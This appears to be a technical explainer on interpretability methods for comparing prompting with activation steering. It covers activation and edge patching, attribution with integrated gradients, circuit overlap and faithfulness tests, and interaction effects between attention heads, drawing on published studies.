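The instruction heads have a larger absolute effect with examples (0.37) than the example heads have with instructions (0.19), but examples also have larger effects on their own heads than instructions do on theirs. Relative to the effect of each format's own heads, the instruction heads have 25% of the effect with examples, and the example heads have 28% with instructions. In the other three main models, the shares are 16% to 23% for the instruction heads and 33% to 50% for the example heads, so the asymmetry reverses. This doesn't account for the accuracy results, but they could have a similar cause. If examples produce stronger activations, vectors made from them would work better whichever heads supplied them. Comparing a strong prompt with a weak steering vector has the same problem.

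The lists may also differ partly because their uninformative prompts differ. A prompt with shuffled answers still shows that there is a task and what an answer looks like, whereas random tokens show neither, so the two rankings are based on slightly different comparisons.

If two prompts for the same task share only 4 to 7 of their top 20 heads, a steered run that shares 5 with one of them overlaps with it about as much as a second prompt would. Many of these heads also help identify the task from the text, a step that steering bypasses.

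### Patching connections

Two runs can use the same heads but connect them differently. A head in layer 14 might pass "Spanish" to an MLP layer in the prompted run and to a later head in the steered run. Patching the head's whole output would not reveal this difference.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) describes the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, with an edge from each node to every later node that reads its output. Because each node adds its output to the residual stream, the input to a node v is the sum of the outputs of all earlier nodes. To patch the edge from u to v, the researcher replaces u's contribution to v's input and leaves u's contribution to every other node's input unchanged.

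The number of edges grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 32,491, and testing each one requires its own forward pass. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients:

effect of edge (u, v) ≈ (u_donor − u_recipient) · ∂S/∂v

Here u_donor and u_recipient are the node's outputs in the two runs, and ∂S/∂v is the gradient of the behavior score with respect to the input of v, taken in the recipient run. The first factor measures how much the signal changes, and the second measures how sensitive the score is to that signal. The whole calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass. To score a whole head or MLP layer instead, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the gradient with respect to the component's own output.

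The estimate assumes that the gradient is constant between the two runs. Suppose an edge raises the margin by 1 nat per unit of signal up to 4 units and has no further effect. The signal is 0 in the baseline run and 10 in the steered run, so the true effect is 4 nats. The gradient in the baseline run is 1, which gives an estimate of 10 nats. The gradient in the steered run is 0, which gives an estimate of 0 and makes the edge look irrelevant.

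Integrated gradients solve this by averaging the gradient along a path between the two runs:

effect of edge (u, v) ≈ (u_donor − u_recipient) · (1/T) Σ_i ∂S/∂v at x_i

x_i = x_recipient + [(i − 0.5)/T] · (x_donor − x_recipient), for i = 1 to T

In the example, ten steps put the signal at 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5. The gradient is 1 at the first four points and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.4 and the estimate is 10 × 0.4 = 4 nats, which is exact. Hanna and colleagues create the path by blending the token embeddings of two prompts, and find that five steps are enough.

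Steering provides an especially natural path. Cheng and colleagues start at the steering layer and replace x_i with

h + [(i − 0.5)/T] · αv

The paper uses T = 10, so the model runs at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% of the full steering strength, and every point on the path is a steered run.

A prompt has no such path, because "dog →" and "house → casa, book → libro, dog →" have different lengths. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that edge attribution patching and its variants all require an aligned counterpart for each input. The researcher can fix this by using neutral text of the same length as a baseline, such as shuffled examples or one of the substitute instructions used by Davidson and colleagues, and then blending the two residual streams at the steering layer instead of at the embeddings. The prompting and steering paths would then start at the same layer, and their edge scores would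 cover the same part of the network.

Gradient scores are best used for choosing which edges to test, and any edge that matters to the conclusion is still worth patching directly. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that plain attribution patching identified circuits well even though its scores were not very accurate estimates of the effects of real patches.

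### Overlapping circuits and interchangeable circuits

To turn the scores into a circuit, the researcher keeps the highest-scoring edges that form complete paths to the output, sets all the others to their baseline values, and measures how much of the effect remains:

faithfulness = [S(circuit only) − S(baseline)] / [S(full model) − S(baseline)]

Cheng and colleagues extended this from single tokens to whole responses. They fed the steered and unsteered runs the same response and, separately at each position, scored the token the steered run preferred against the one the unsteered run preferred. They then averaged each edge's score over thousands of positions, including only edges from the steering layer onward.

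| Model | Edges available | Edges needed for 85% faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8,790 | 900 (10%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 124,441 | 13,500 (11%) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 195,865 | 16,100 (8%) |

In the reverse test, which kept only the edges outside the circuit, faithfulness was close to zero, so the remaining 90% of the network could not produce the effect on its own.

Given a circuit for each route, one can count the edges they share, but the degree of overlap depends on the measure. Suppose the steered circuit has 900 edges, the prompted circuit has 1,800, and they share 850. The Jaccard index is 850/1,850, or 46%, which suggests that the circuits are quite different. Dividing the number of shared edges by the size of the smaller circuit gives 850/900, or 94%. The second measure is usually more informative here, because the prompted run may use everything the steered run uses, plus extra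 heads that keep attending to the prompt.

*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) found a similar relationship between circuits in protein language models, which process amino acids instead of words. The circuit for detecting approximate repeats contained most of the components of the two circuits for exact repeats. It also worked on exact repeats, with a faithfulness above 1.

Both high and low overlap between circuits can mislead. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits from plain and integrated gradients in GPT-2 small. Both overlapped heavily with circuits found by real patching, but the plain-gradient circuits were less faithful, presumably because a few missing edges can break a path. Low overlap can mislead because a model may have several circuits that each suffice for the same task, which *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls circuit non-uniqueness. Two runs of the same search could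 then return different circuits for a single route.

The stronger test is to run one route with only the other route's circuit active. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) divides the result by the faithfulness of the route's own circuit:

cross-circuit score = F(A, circuit of B) / F(A, circuit of A)

If the steered run has a faithfulness of 0.80 on the prompted circuit and 0.86 on its own, the score is 0.80 / 0.86, or 93%. Dividing keeps the imperfections of a small circuit from counting as a difference between the routes.

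Cheng and colleagues ran this test in Gemma and Llama on their three refusal vectors: a difference-in-means vector, one trained to make suitable responses more likely, and one trained to make the model prefer suitable responses over unsuitable ones. The vectors largely worked through each other's circuits. These circuits overlapped by roughly 90%, measured as a share of the smaller circuit's edges, while random circuits containing a tenth of the network would overlap by only about 10%.

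Their control for the swap, random circuits of twice the size, is easy to beat because random edges may form few complete paths from the steering layer to the output. A circuit for an unrelated behavior, steered at the same layer, would be a much stricter control. If it also preserved most of the refusal effect, the shared edges would be part of a general route from that layer to the output. They also added all three vectors at the same layer, which makes similar circuits more likely, and tested only refusal.

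### Attention patterns and values

A researcher can patch a head's attention pattern separately from the values it copies. If run 1 is the donor and run 2 the recipient, the two basic patches are

pattern patch: A₁V₂

output patch: A₁V₁

where A is the matrix of attention weights and V contains the values. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, give a clear example. They studied looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times, on tasks that involve following links from one item to the next. Suppose the donor is at C and reads the link C → D. The recipient is at A and should read A → B, but its text also contains C → E. A pattern patch makes the recipient look up C in its own text and answer E. An output patch brings over the donor's answer, D.

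In Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model, patching the attention pattern produced E in 71.1% of cases, and patching the output produced D in 93.8%. The translation task could use the same design with two prompts of equal length, one with Spanish examples and one with French. If the values carry the language, copying the Spanish run's attention pattern into the French run should leave the answer in French.

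Copying an attention pattern between a prompted run and an ordinary steered run is harder, because the prompted pattern includes weights for "casa" and "libro", which the steered text doesn't contain. Adding neutral text of equal length to the steered run makes the dimensions match. In many recent models, several heads also share one set of values, so patching the values for one head can change the others. Wessel avoids this second problem by patching each head's output after the weighted average.

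At each step of a response, Cheng and colleagues first ran the model without steering and saved its attention patterns. They then ran it with steering, but with the attention patterns in every layer frozen to the saved ones. The table shows how much of the steering effect disappeared on average in this test and three similar ones.

| What they removed from the steered run | Average loss |
|---|---|
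| All changes to attention patterns | 8.83% |
| All changes to values | 64.00% |
| The vector's direct contribution to values | 47.00% |
| The vector's direct contribution to MLP layers | 45.17% |

The loss from freezing the patterns ranged from 3% to 15% across models and test sets. Much of the change in what heads copy is the same for every input, because each head multiplies the added vector by its own fixed matrices. The losses add up to more than 100% because one change can depend on another.

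The circuit results are slightly less clear-cut. In the Llama circuit for the difference-in-means vector, 35% of the edges lead into queries, which help set the attention patterns. This compares with 58% of all available edges and only about 6% of the thousand most important ones. So the vector does affect attention, but not in ways that matter much for refusal.

Wu and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They steered each loop with a trained linear map that changes the hidden state before the model processes it again. In Ouro, the steered model answered 251 of 256 questions correctly, and the unsteered model answered none correctly. Copying the steered attention patterns of 16 heads into the unsteered run produced 248 correct answers, while copying only the values produced none. Copying unsteered patterns into the steered run reduced the score to zero.

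The effect was weaker in their small graph models, where steered patterns raised accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%. Full steering raised it to 99.7%, so the patterns produced 37% of the full improvement. Exchanging patterns between runs steered toward different targets was more effective. Putting the patterns for a two-step move into a run steered to take one step raised the share of two-step answers from 0.1% to 65.9%.

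The difference in tasks probably explains part of the disagreement. To follow a link, the model has to find the right place in the text, which attention patterns do. Refusing a request depends more on how the model responds to text it has already read. Translating "dog" may be closer to refusal, since the model has to read the same word for both languages.

The other likely reason is the type of steering. *DISCO* (2025) proves that, ignoring normalization, the softmax cancels whatever a constant vector adds to the keys, and shows that the change to the query remains. If the vector adds a to the query, the score for position i rises by a · k_i, which draws attention toward positions whose keys align with a. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) finds that steering the queries redirects attention, a side effect that harms the model's general abilities. The linear map used by Wu and colleagues changes each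 token's state differently, so it can also act through the keys. The two studies differ in both task and method, and neither shows which difference matters more.

The layer where a steering vector is added also affects the path by which it changes the output. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train vectors, one layer at a time, to improve mathematical reasoning. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last layer's vector mostly raised the probability of starting the answer with "To". Adding "To" to the prompt without the vector gave about three quarters of the vector's accuracy gain.

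The vector one layer earlier still passed through a full block. Sinii and colleagues traced its effect by adding it to some inputs within that block and not others, which amounts to patching the edges that leave the steering layer. When the vector skipped attention and went only to the MLP layer, it kept over half of its gain. Also adding it to the values of one particular head recovered the rest, while adding it to any single head's queries or keys had little effect. In Llama 3.1-8B, skipping attention kept about 70% of the gain, but no single head accounted for the rest.

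A steering vector added near the output can raise the right token's logit directly, skipping components that both a prompt and a vector added at an earlier layer would use. A finding that steering and prompting use different components may therefore apply only to the steering layer tested.

### Adding a prompted run

Cheng and colleagues compared only steered runs, but their method would extend naturally to prompted runs. To produce training text for two of their vectors, they prefixed harmless questions with an instruction to treat them as dangerous and refuse. A comparison of prompting with steering could use that instruction as follows.

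1. Run each harmless question in three ways: with neutral text in front (baseline), with the instruction in front (prompted), and with the neutral text plus the vector (steered). The neutral text and the instruction should have the same number of tokens.
2. Adjust the vector's strength until the prompted and steered runs favor refusal equally.
3. Feed all three runs the same refusal. Repeat this with refusals written by the prompted run and by the steered run.
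4. Score the edges from the steering layer onward for each route, and find the smallest circuit that reaches 85% faithfulness.
5. Run each route on the other's circuit and divide by its score on its own circuit.

The earlier layers of the prompted run must stay unchanged throughout, because most of the instruction's effect enters there. The experiment has four possible results.

| Steered run on the prompted circuit | Prompted run on the steered circuit | Most likely explanation |
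|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Both routes can use the same later components |
| Works | Fails | The prompt needs extra components, such as heads still reading the instruction |
| Fails | Works | The vector needs extra components |
| Fails | Fails | The routes depend on different components |

The second outcome seems the most likely at an early steering layer. The attention test could show whether it occurs because later heads keep reading the instruction. The researcher would hold the prompted run's attention patterns at their baseline values only after the steering layer. If the prompt then lost about as little of its effect as the vectors did, the model would have finished collecting the instruction by that layer. A much larger loss would mean that later heads were still using the instruction.

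Even if each run's circuit also worked for the other run, the shared edges could carry different signals in the two runs. To test this, the researcher would set those edges to their baseline values in the prompted run, copy in the steered run's activations along them, and measure how much of the refusal effect returned.

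## Telling a shared state from a shared answer

If a researcher replaces a prompted activation with a steered one and the model still answers "perro", the steered activation may contain the instruction "translate into Spanish", which later layers apply to "dog", or it may just push the output toward "perro". To tell which, the researcher can change what the model has to compute after the swap and see whether the answer changes accordingly. Shih and colleagues did this in a task with exact rules, then compared a steering vector with the activations that a prompt produces. Their experiment is the closest published test of prompting against steering.

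### A state the model computes from

Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to read a list of moves and write down the state after each one. A state such as (11, 0) has two visible bits and one hidden bit. The visible bits depend only on which moves have occurred, while the hidden bit also depends on their order. The model prints all three, so "hidden" only means the bit takes more work to compute.

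The rules come from two mathematical groups with eight elements each, the quaternion group and the dihedral group. In the quaternion version, two of the four moves work like this:

- Q flips the first visible bit. It also flips the hidden bit if the first visible bit was 1.
- T flips the second visible bit. It also flips the hidden bit if exactly one of the visible bits was 1.

Starting from (00, 0), Q leads to (10, 0), and T then leads to (11, 1). In the opposite order, T leads to (01, 0), and Q then leads to (11, 0).

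Suppose the model has just written (11, 1). The researchers changed the layer-12 activation at the token for the hidden bit and left the written text unchanged. They added the average activation for (11, 0) minus the average for (11, 1), keeping only the part inside a 16-dimensional subspace of the 3,584-dimensional residual stream. This edit is a small difference-in-means steering vector. If the model computes its next state from this activation, it should continue as though it had written (11, 0).

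| Next move | Next state from the written (11, 1) | Next state from the edited (11, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Q | (01, 0) | (01, 1) |
| T | (10, 1) | (10, 0) |

On new items, the next hidden bit matched the edited state 80% of the time in the quaternion group and 91% in the dihedral group. Edits of the same rank in a random subspace, or in directions outside the chosen subspace, produced a match about 2% of the time.

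The table also shows how to rule out the possibility that the edit just favors one answer. An edit that always promoted a hidden bit of 1 would be right when the next move is Q and wrong when it is T. In the move-swap control, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state and changed the move. The model gave the bit that fits the actual move more often than the bit that fits the other move, by 57 percentage points in the quaternion group and 68 in the dihedral group.

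The prompt lists all the moves in advance, so the activation at the current state might already contain the next answer. The conflicting-continuation control tests this by copying an activation from a run with a different next move. Suppose the donor run was at (11, 0) and its next move was T, which gives a hidden bit of 0. The recipient's next move is Q, which gives a hidden bit of 1 from the same state. The model gave the answer for the recipient's move 80% of the time in the quaternion group and 90% in the dihedral group, so the activation mostly carried the state rather than the donor's answer.

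This control is also a small comparison of text with steering. The copied activation comes from a run whose text contained the new state, while the original edit adds a vector to a run whose text contained the old one. Both redirected the next step about equally often, so later layers seem to use this one bit in the same way whether text or a vector set it.

A model can contain a readable state without using it. Even in the original pretrained model, a linear classifier could read the hidden bit perfectly at the edited token, because the bit is printed there. But that model and a version trained only on final answers stayed at chance in the editing test. Training on the running states raised agreement with the edited state above chance, including in Mistral-7B, where it was 93% and 94%.

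An edit that made the model work out the original answer and then reverse it would also pass all of these tests, because in both groups flipping the hidden bit of a state flips the hidden bit of the next state, whatever the move. Testing a variable with more than two values would rule this out.

The model also doesn't rely on the edited activation alone. In the quaternion group, blocking one attention connection in layer 22, from the hidden-bit token to the position that predicts the next state, removed 94% of the edit's effect. With that connection blocked and no edit, the model still predicted about 80% of next states correctly, so it must have another source for the hidden bit.

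### A function vector in the same task

Shih and colleagues then steered the quaternion model with function vectors at the same token and layer. This produced the target next state on 64% of new items, which they describe as approaching the 80% achieved by the direct edit.

The gap is larger than it looks, because 64% is only modestly better than the score a vector would get by pushing the next hidden bit to a fixed value. Such a vector would be right half the time if all four moves were equally common. The other two moves are the inverses of Q and T, and in the quaternion group a move and its inverse always lead to opposite hidden bits.

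The function vector's change also differed from the direct edit. It was 2.2 times as large, its median cosine similarity with the direct edit was 0.25, and at most 13% of its squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace. Shih and colleagues point out that later layers could still convert it into the same state. Because very different vectors can have the same effect, a move-swap test of the function vector would be more informative than its angle to the direct edit.

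### The prompt's activation against the steering vector

In the next experiment, Shih and colleagues use ordinary word tasks to test what they call the correspondence hypothesis, that a function vector works by recreating the activation the model naturally produces at that layer when it performs the task. If so, copying in the natural activation should make the model perform the task, and the vector should still do so when scaled down to the size of the natural change.

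The donor prompt has ten correct examples. The recipient prompt has the same inputs, outputs and query, so the tokens line up, but its outputs are shuffled. Qwen2.5-7B converted verbs from present to past tense, with steering after layer 7, and Llama-3.1-8B translated English into Spanish, with steering after layer 8. Each model received 64 prompts not used to build or tune the vector.

The behavior score is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of another answer from the same task, such as "gato" when the right answer is "perro". The shuffled examples already show that the answer should be Spanish, so the score mainly measures whether the model translates the query word.

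For a reference effect, Shih and colleagues replaced the final token's activation with the donor's at the steering layer and every later layer. This raised the margin by 4.41 nats in Qwen and 2.64 in Llama, and both models then preferred the right answer on all 64 prompts. The table gives the other effects as a share of that gain.

| Change to the final token at one layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
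|---|---|---|
| Replace with the donor's activation | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Add the function vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Add the prompt's own change, enlarged to the vector's length | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Add the average change from other prompts, enlarged | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Add the other task's function vector, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
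| Add a random vector, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Both predictions fail. The donor's activation has almost no effect, and the vector works only when it is 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. A vector that long may also activate pathways that ordinary text does not.

The natural-size result adds less than it seems to, however. If a vector's effect were proportional to its length, shortening Qwen's vector 77-fold would reduce its effect from 0.544 to 0.007, which is what Shih and colleagues measured. The donor's activation in Qwen was at least as effective as a function vector of the same size (0.014 against 0.007), and the prompt's own change, when enlarged, worked about as well as the vector. So the prompt's change at this layer in Qwen is weak, but its direction is useful.

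Qwen's response isn't specific to the task, though, because the vector for Spanish translation improved performance on the past-tense task just as much. Perhaps both vectors make the model use the query word instead of copying an answer from the examples, but the experiment doesn't test this.

The Llama results are better evidence that the routes differ. Llama's function vector had a large effect, while the change from the prompt had none, even at the same length. So at layer 8, the vector must be doing something that the prompt's activation does not.

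### What the failed patch leaves open

Copying the donor's activation at layer 8 fails, perhaps because the prompt has not yet taken effect by that layer. Shih and colleagues built Llama's vector from the output of a head in layer 13, and Qwen's from heads in layers 16 to 18. In the prompted run, those heads write to the final token well after the layer where the researchers added the vector. The donor's activation at layer 8 therefore can't contain the output of a head in layer 13.

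Other studies that patched between prompted runs also suggest that the layer was too early. Layers 7 and 8 are only about a quarter of the way through the network. In Dumas and colleagues' experiment, patches began to transfer the output language only at layer 12 of 32. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) selected layers by how well the activations fit a task subspace, and in pretrained models those layers were 41% to 71% of the way through.

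Prompt activations from a single layer can be effective. Todd and colleagues averaged GPT-J's final-token activation over many prompts with correct examples, then added the average to prompts with shuffled examples. Accuracy rose from 39.1% to 79.5%, compared with 90.8% for the function vector. They added the average to the existing activation instead of replacing it, so this is a stronger intervention than a patch.

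Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, took one token's activation at one layer from prompts with examples and used it to replace the activation in prompts with none. They used Gemma 3 models and chose the best layer for each task. This worked well for most of their 14 simple tasks, usually in the middle layers.

The recipient also matters, because in Shih and colleagues' experiment later heads can still attend to the shuffled examples and overwrite the patch, whereas Li and colleagues' recipients contained no examples. A fairer test would patch a bare query such as "dog →" at every layer.

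The information also doesn't have to be at the final token. For two counting tasks, the patches by Li and colleagues recovered less than half of the accuracy that 32 examples gave. When a prompt called for several different tasks in a row, the state at the final colon covered only the first task, and the states for later tasks formed at the commas between answers. In Wessel's pattern task, the best patch combined heads that act at different positions. In such cases, a patch at one token would miss part of the state.

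Shih and colleagues acknowledge that their patch can't rule out a state at another position, one spread over several activations, or one that forms later. They also tested only one task and one layer per model, and chose both because steering worked well there. The task, layer and steering strength all differ between Qwen and Llama, so the contrast in their results may have little to do with the models themselves.

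### Subtracting the vector later

Another experiment tests whether the model quickly turns the vector into a task state of its own. Shih and colleagues added the vector at the usual layer and subtracted it again at a later one. Just before the subtraction, the residual stream is

baseline state + αv + changes that the layers in between made in response

Subtracting αv leaves only the baseline state and those changes. If they already contain a complete task state, the steering effect should survive.

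The effect didn't survive early subtraction for any of the 14 vectors tested, which covered two models and four word tasks. Much of it remained only when subtraction was delayed until layers 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama. By then, comparison vectors of matched length also affected the answer, so the surviving effect may not have been specific to the task.

This shows that the model keeps depending on the vector for many layers, but a genuine state could behave the same way. In the quaternion task, most of the edit's effect passes through a connection in layer 22, so subtracting the edit at layer 15 would presumably erase most of that effect, even though the edit did change the state that the model computes from. Information can stay in the residual stream until a later layer uses it, without any layer copying it.

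Subtraction can also overshoot. If the layers in between have already removed 30% of the vector, subtracting all of it leaves −0.3αv, which pushes against the task. For comparison, the researcher could copy the prompt's change into the baseline run at one layer, subtract it at a later one, and see whether its effect disappears at similar depths.

### Remapping the labels

Shih and colleagues also tested whether the vector promotes whichever answer is correct. They assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels, then reversed the assignment. Let g₀ and g₁ be the vector's effect on the margin of label 0 over label 1 when label 0 is correct and when label 1 is correct. Then

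S = (g₀ − g₁)/2

T = (g₀ + g₁)/2

S measures how much the effect follows the correct answer, and T measures how much it favors the same label regardless of which label is correct. A vector that always favors the correct label by 2 nats has g₀ = 2 and g₁ = −2, so S = 2 and T = 0. A vector that always favors label 0 by 2 nats has S = 0 and T = 2.

S was −0.315 in Qwen and −0.250 in Llama, so the vectors pushed slightly away from the correct answer. T was −1.094 in Qwen and 0.225 in Llama. Without steering, Qwen followed the assigned labels on 93% of the pairs and Llama on 70%. These results rule out a general "correct answer" signal. They are weaker evidence against a task state, because a vector built to make the model write Spanish words may not help it choose between arbitrary labels.

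Labels are a bigger problem when the vector itself comes from multiple-choice questions. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, compared steered with unsteered runs on NormBank, a dataset that rates behavior in a given situation as taboo, normal or expected. They built vectors while A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then changed what the letters meant. Across five remappings and four models, the vectors raised the margin for the old letters by 3.00 to 4.13 on average. They changed the margin for the intended meanings by −0.97 to 2.18.

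The pattern has exceptions. In a larger version of the test that also varied the symbols and their order, Qwen's vectors followed the meaning more than the letter. The same was true of the vectors for Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions rated bad, ok or good, when averaged across models.

The token just before the answer tends to be the most effective source for a vector, but on multiple-choice questions its state may include the answer letter. A prompted run and a steered run could then match because "C" is the likely answer in both, even if they have no representation of what is expected in common. When Gao and colleagues built the NormBank vectors from the end of the scenario, before the answer options appeared, the letter effect almost disappeared.

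### Changing the next operation

A state that later layers use should support more than one operation. In a simple example from Anthropic, once its model Claude has an internal representation of "France", Claude can use that representation to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. To test a prompt and a vector this way, a researcher would establish the state first and choose the operation afterward.

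Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, used much of this design with programming tasks. Each prompt starts with a description of the function to write and the programming language to use, and ends with the same closing text. After the model has processed the prompt, the researchers block attention to the description, so the model must write the program from the activations at the closing text. They edit those activations at many positions and layers, which avoids relying on a single token.

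To change the function, they compute the average difference between prompts for the two functions, using only programming languages other than the target, so the edit can't contain the finished program in the target language. These edits generally worked almost as well as edits built from the target language itself in the three strongest models, in a 13-billion-parameter recurrent model, and across a range of tests on four tasks. The resulting programs had to pass six unit tests. Separate edits for function and language also worked together when the prompt specified neither. The donor and recipient descriptions used exactly the same wording, which probably helped.

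Christensen and colleagues also trained two small transformers on artificial data. Combined edits succeeded in 99% of trials in the model with an eight-token attention window but in only 9% in the model with unrestricted attention, although both predicted the data equally well. Once the researchers blocked the description, even the unrestricted model's own prompt left little usable information at the closing text. A failed edit there therefore doesn't rule out a reusable state elsewhere in the model. Before testing a steered run, a researcher should confirm that the prompted run still works with its prompt blocked.

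For the translation task, the plain text could begin with a fixed marker such as "Ready:", followed by the word and the operation. In the prompted run, an instruction to answer in Spanish comes before the marker, and the researcher blocks tokens after the marker from attending to that instruction. In the steered run, neutral text replaces the instruction, and the researcher adds the steering vector at the marker.

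| Text after "Ready:" | If the marker holds "answer in Spanish" | If the vector only promotes "perro" | If the vector promotes Spanish words |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog → | perro | perro | perro |
| house → | casa | perro | casa |
| first letter of the answer for dog → | p | perro | a Spanish word |

The researcher matches the two runs on plain translation and then keeps the coefficient fixed. Retuning it for each operation would let the vector fit each answer separately. Operations the prompted run can't perform aren't useful for the comparison.

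Function vectors pass the test in the second row, since one vector works for many words. They also pass some harder tests. Todd and colleagues combined vectors for copying the first item of a list, copying the last item, and naming the capital of the first country. With the combined vector, GPT-J named the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% for a prompt with ten examples. But with a vector built the same way for translating the last word into French, it succeeded only 6% of the time, compared with 45% for the prompt. A vector may therefore work like a task state for some operations but not for others.

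To compare the routes over many operations, a researcher can borrow a measure from Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*. They record a model's state before choosing the operation, and compare two states by the answers that follow:

distance = average over operations k of JS(p(answer | state 1, k), p(answer | state 2, k))

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. Ma and colleagues also report the distance for the worst group of operations, because a good average can hide a complete failure on one of them. They applied the measure to states that came from text, but it would work equally well for comparing a prompted state with a steered one.

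A small distance between the activations is still not enough to show a shared state, because two routes that always give the right answer will agree even if they reach it separately. The researcher should therefore also swap the activations at the marker, ideally with conflicting targets. If the prompt asks for Spanish and the vector for French, moving the steered activations into the prompted run should change the first letter from "p", for "perro", to "c", for "chien". Shared mistakes would also suggest a shared mechanism, because two separate mechanisms have little reason to fail on the same words and operations.

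## Compensation and interaction between components

How much a component seems to matter depends on what the rest of the network is doing when a researcher patches it. A toy network with two heads is enough to show the problem. Each head writes 1 if it has found a reason to answer in Spanish and 0 if it hasn't, and the behavior score is

score = min(1, a + b)

Both heads are on in the prompted run and off in the baseline run. Testing head a takes four forward passes.

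| Run | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prompted, with a from the baseline run | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Baseline, with a from the prompted run | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When either of two components is sufficient, as with the heads in Heimersheim and Nanda's circuit, removing component a from the prompted run changes nothing, while restoring it alone in the baseline run produces the full effect. The interaction effect is the removal effect minus the restoration effect, 0 − 1 = −1.

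A steering vector that turns on head a and leaves b off also gives a score of 1, and head a writes the same output as in the prompted run. But removing a from the steered run drops the score to 0, because b is off and can't compensate. A researcher who ran only knockouts would conclude that steering depends on head a and prompting doesn't, although the head does the same job in both.

Patching can just as easily suggest a shared mechanism where there is none. Suppose the prompt activates only head a and the vector activates only head b. If the researcher patches both heads together, each run's activations fully rescue the behavior in the other run, even though the two runs have no active head in common.

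### The size of the interaction

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the same gap can appear at any component of a transformer. Information always has a way around the component, through the residual stream and the other heads in its layer, and they call this the bypass. A patch changes the component but leaves the bypass as it was. With B for the baseline run, P for the prompted run, Y for the behavior score and c for the component,

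pure indirect effect = Y(B with c from P) − Y(B)

interaction = Y(P) − Y(B with c from P) − Y(P with c from B) + Y(B)

Denoising measures the pure indirect effect, and noising measures that effect plus the interaction. The noising result has also been called the natural indirect effect, a name Pearl used for the denoising result. In the worked example for layer 14, the four margins were 3, −1.2, 0 and −4, so the interaction is 3 + 1.2 − 0 − 4 = 0.2 nats. The two directions nearly agree here, with denoising giving 2.8 nats and noising giving 3.

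If the score is a smooth function of the residual stream, the interaction has an upper limit:

|interaction| ≤ ‖change in c‖ · ‖change in the bypass‖ · K

Both changes are differences between the baseline and prompted runs. K is the maximum curvature of the score in the region between the four passes (formally, the largest spectral norm of the score's matrix of second derivatives). If the score is linear there, K and the interaction are both zero, however far apart the runs are.

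Prompted and steered runs are both likely to be far from the baseline run. A prompt that adds an instruction or a set of examples changes the stream much more than replacing one word does. In a steered run, the bypass of every later component includes the added vector, which may be many times longer than a typical natural change. The limit on the interaction is also a product of two distances. If doubling the coefficient doubles both distances, the limit rises fourfold, while a linear effect would only double. This doesn't prove that the interactions are large, but it makes it unsafe to assume they are small.

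Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of several models twice, once by noising and once by denoising, to see how much interaction matters in practice. They compared pairs of prompts and did not use steering. One task was indirect object identification, where the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should answer "Mary".

| Task | How the two prompts differ | Correlation of the two rankings |
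|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect objects | The names are swapped | 0.919 |
| Indirect objects | All the names are new and none is repeated | 0.509 |

In GPT-2 medium, the last of these correlations falls to 0.15, so the two rankings have almost nothing in common.

The two indirect-object rows differ only in the baseline prompt. The lists of important heads for a prompt and a vector could therefore disagree just because the baseline was shuffled examples for one and the plain text for the other.

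### Heads that depend on other heads

The indirect-object task in GPT-2 small is good for studying interactions because earlier researchers had already worked out what most of the 26 heads in its circuit do. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each head's effect on the logit difference between the two names over 1,000 pairs of prompts.

| Head | Role | Denoising | Interaction | Noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
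| Layer 9, head 9 | Copies the right name to the output | 2.58 | −2.28 | 0.29 |
| Layer 5, head 5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.02 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| Layer 10, head 7 | Pushes against the right name | −1.61 | 0.37 | −1.25 |

The first head ranks first of 144 by denoising and twelfth by noising. Restoring it alone recovers much of the behavior, but corrupting it has little effect when the rest of the network is intact. The second head ranks nineteenth by denoising and second by noising, because its output is useful only when the later heads that read it are also working normally.

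Groups of heads interact too. Replacing the outputs of all 26 circuit heads with their outputs from the other prompt lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68, and the larger knockout lowered it less on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. This happened because knocking out the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was also knocked out. The interaction between the two groups was −2.52.

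This affects the circuit tests for prompting and steering, because they set everything outside a circuit to its baseline values. If doing so helps one route and hurts the other, the same circuit will get two different faithfulness scores even if both routes use it the same way.

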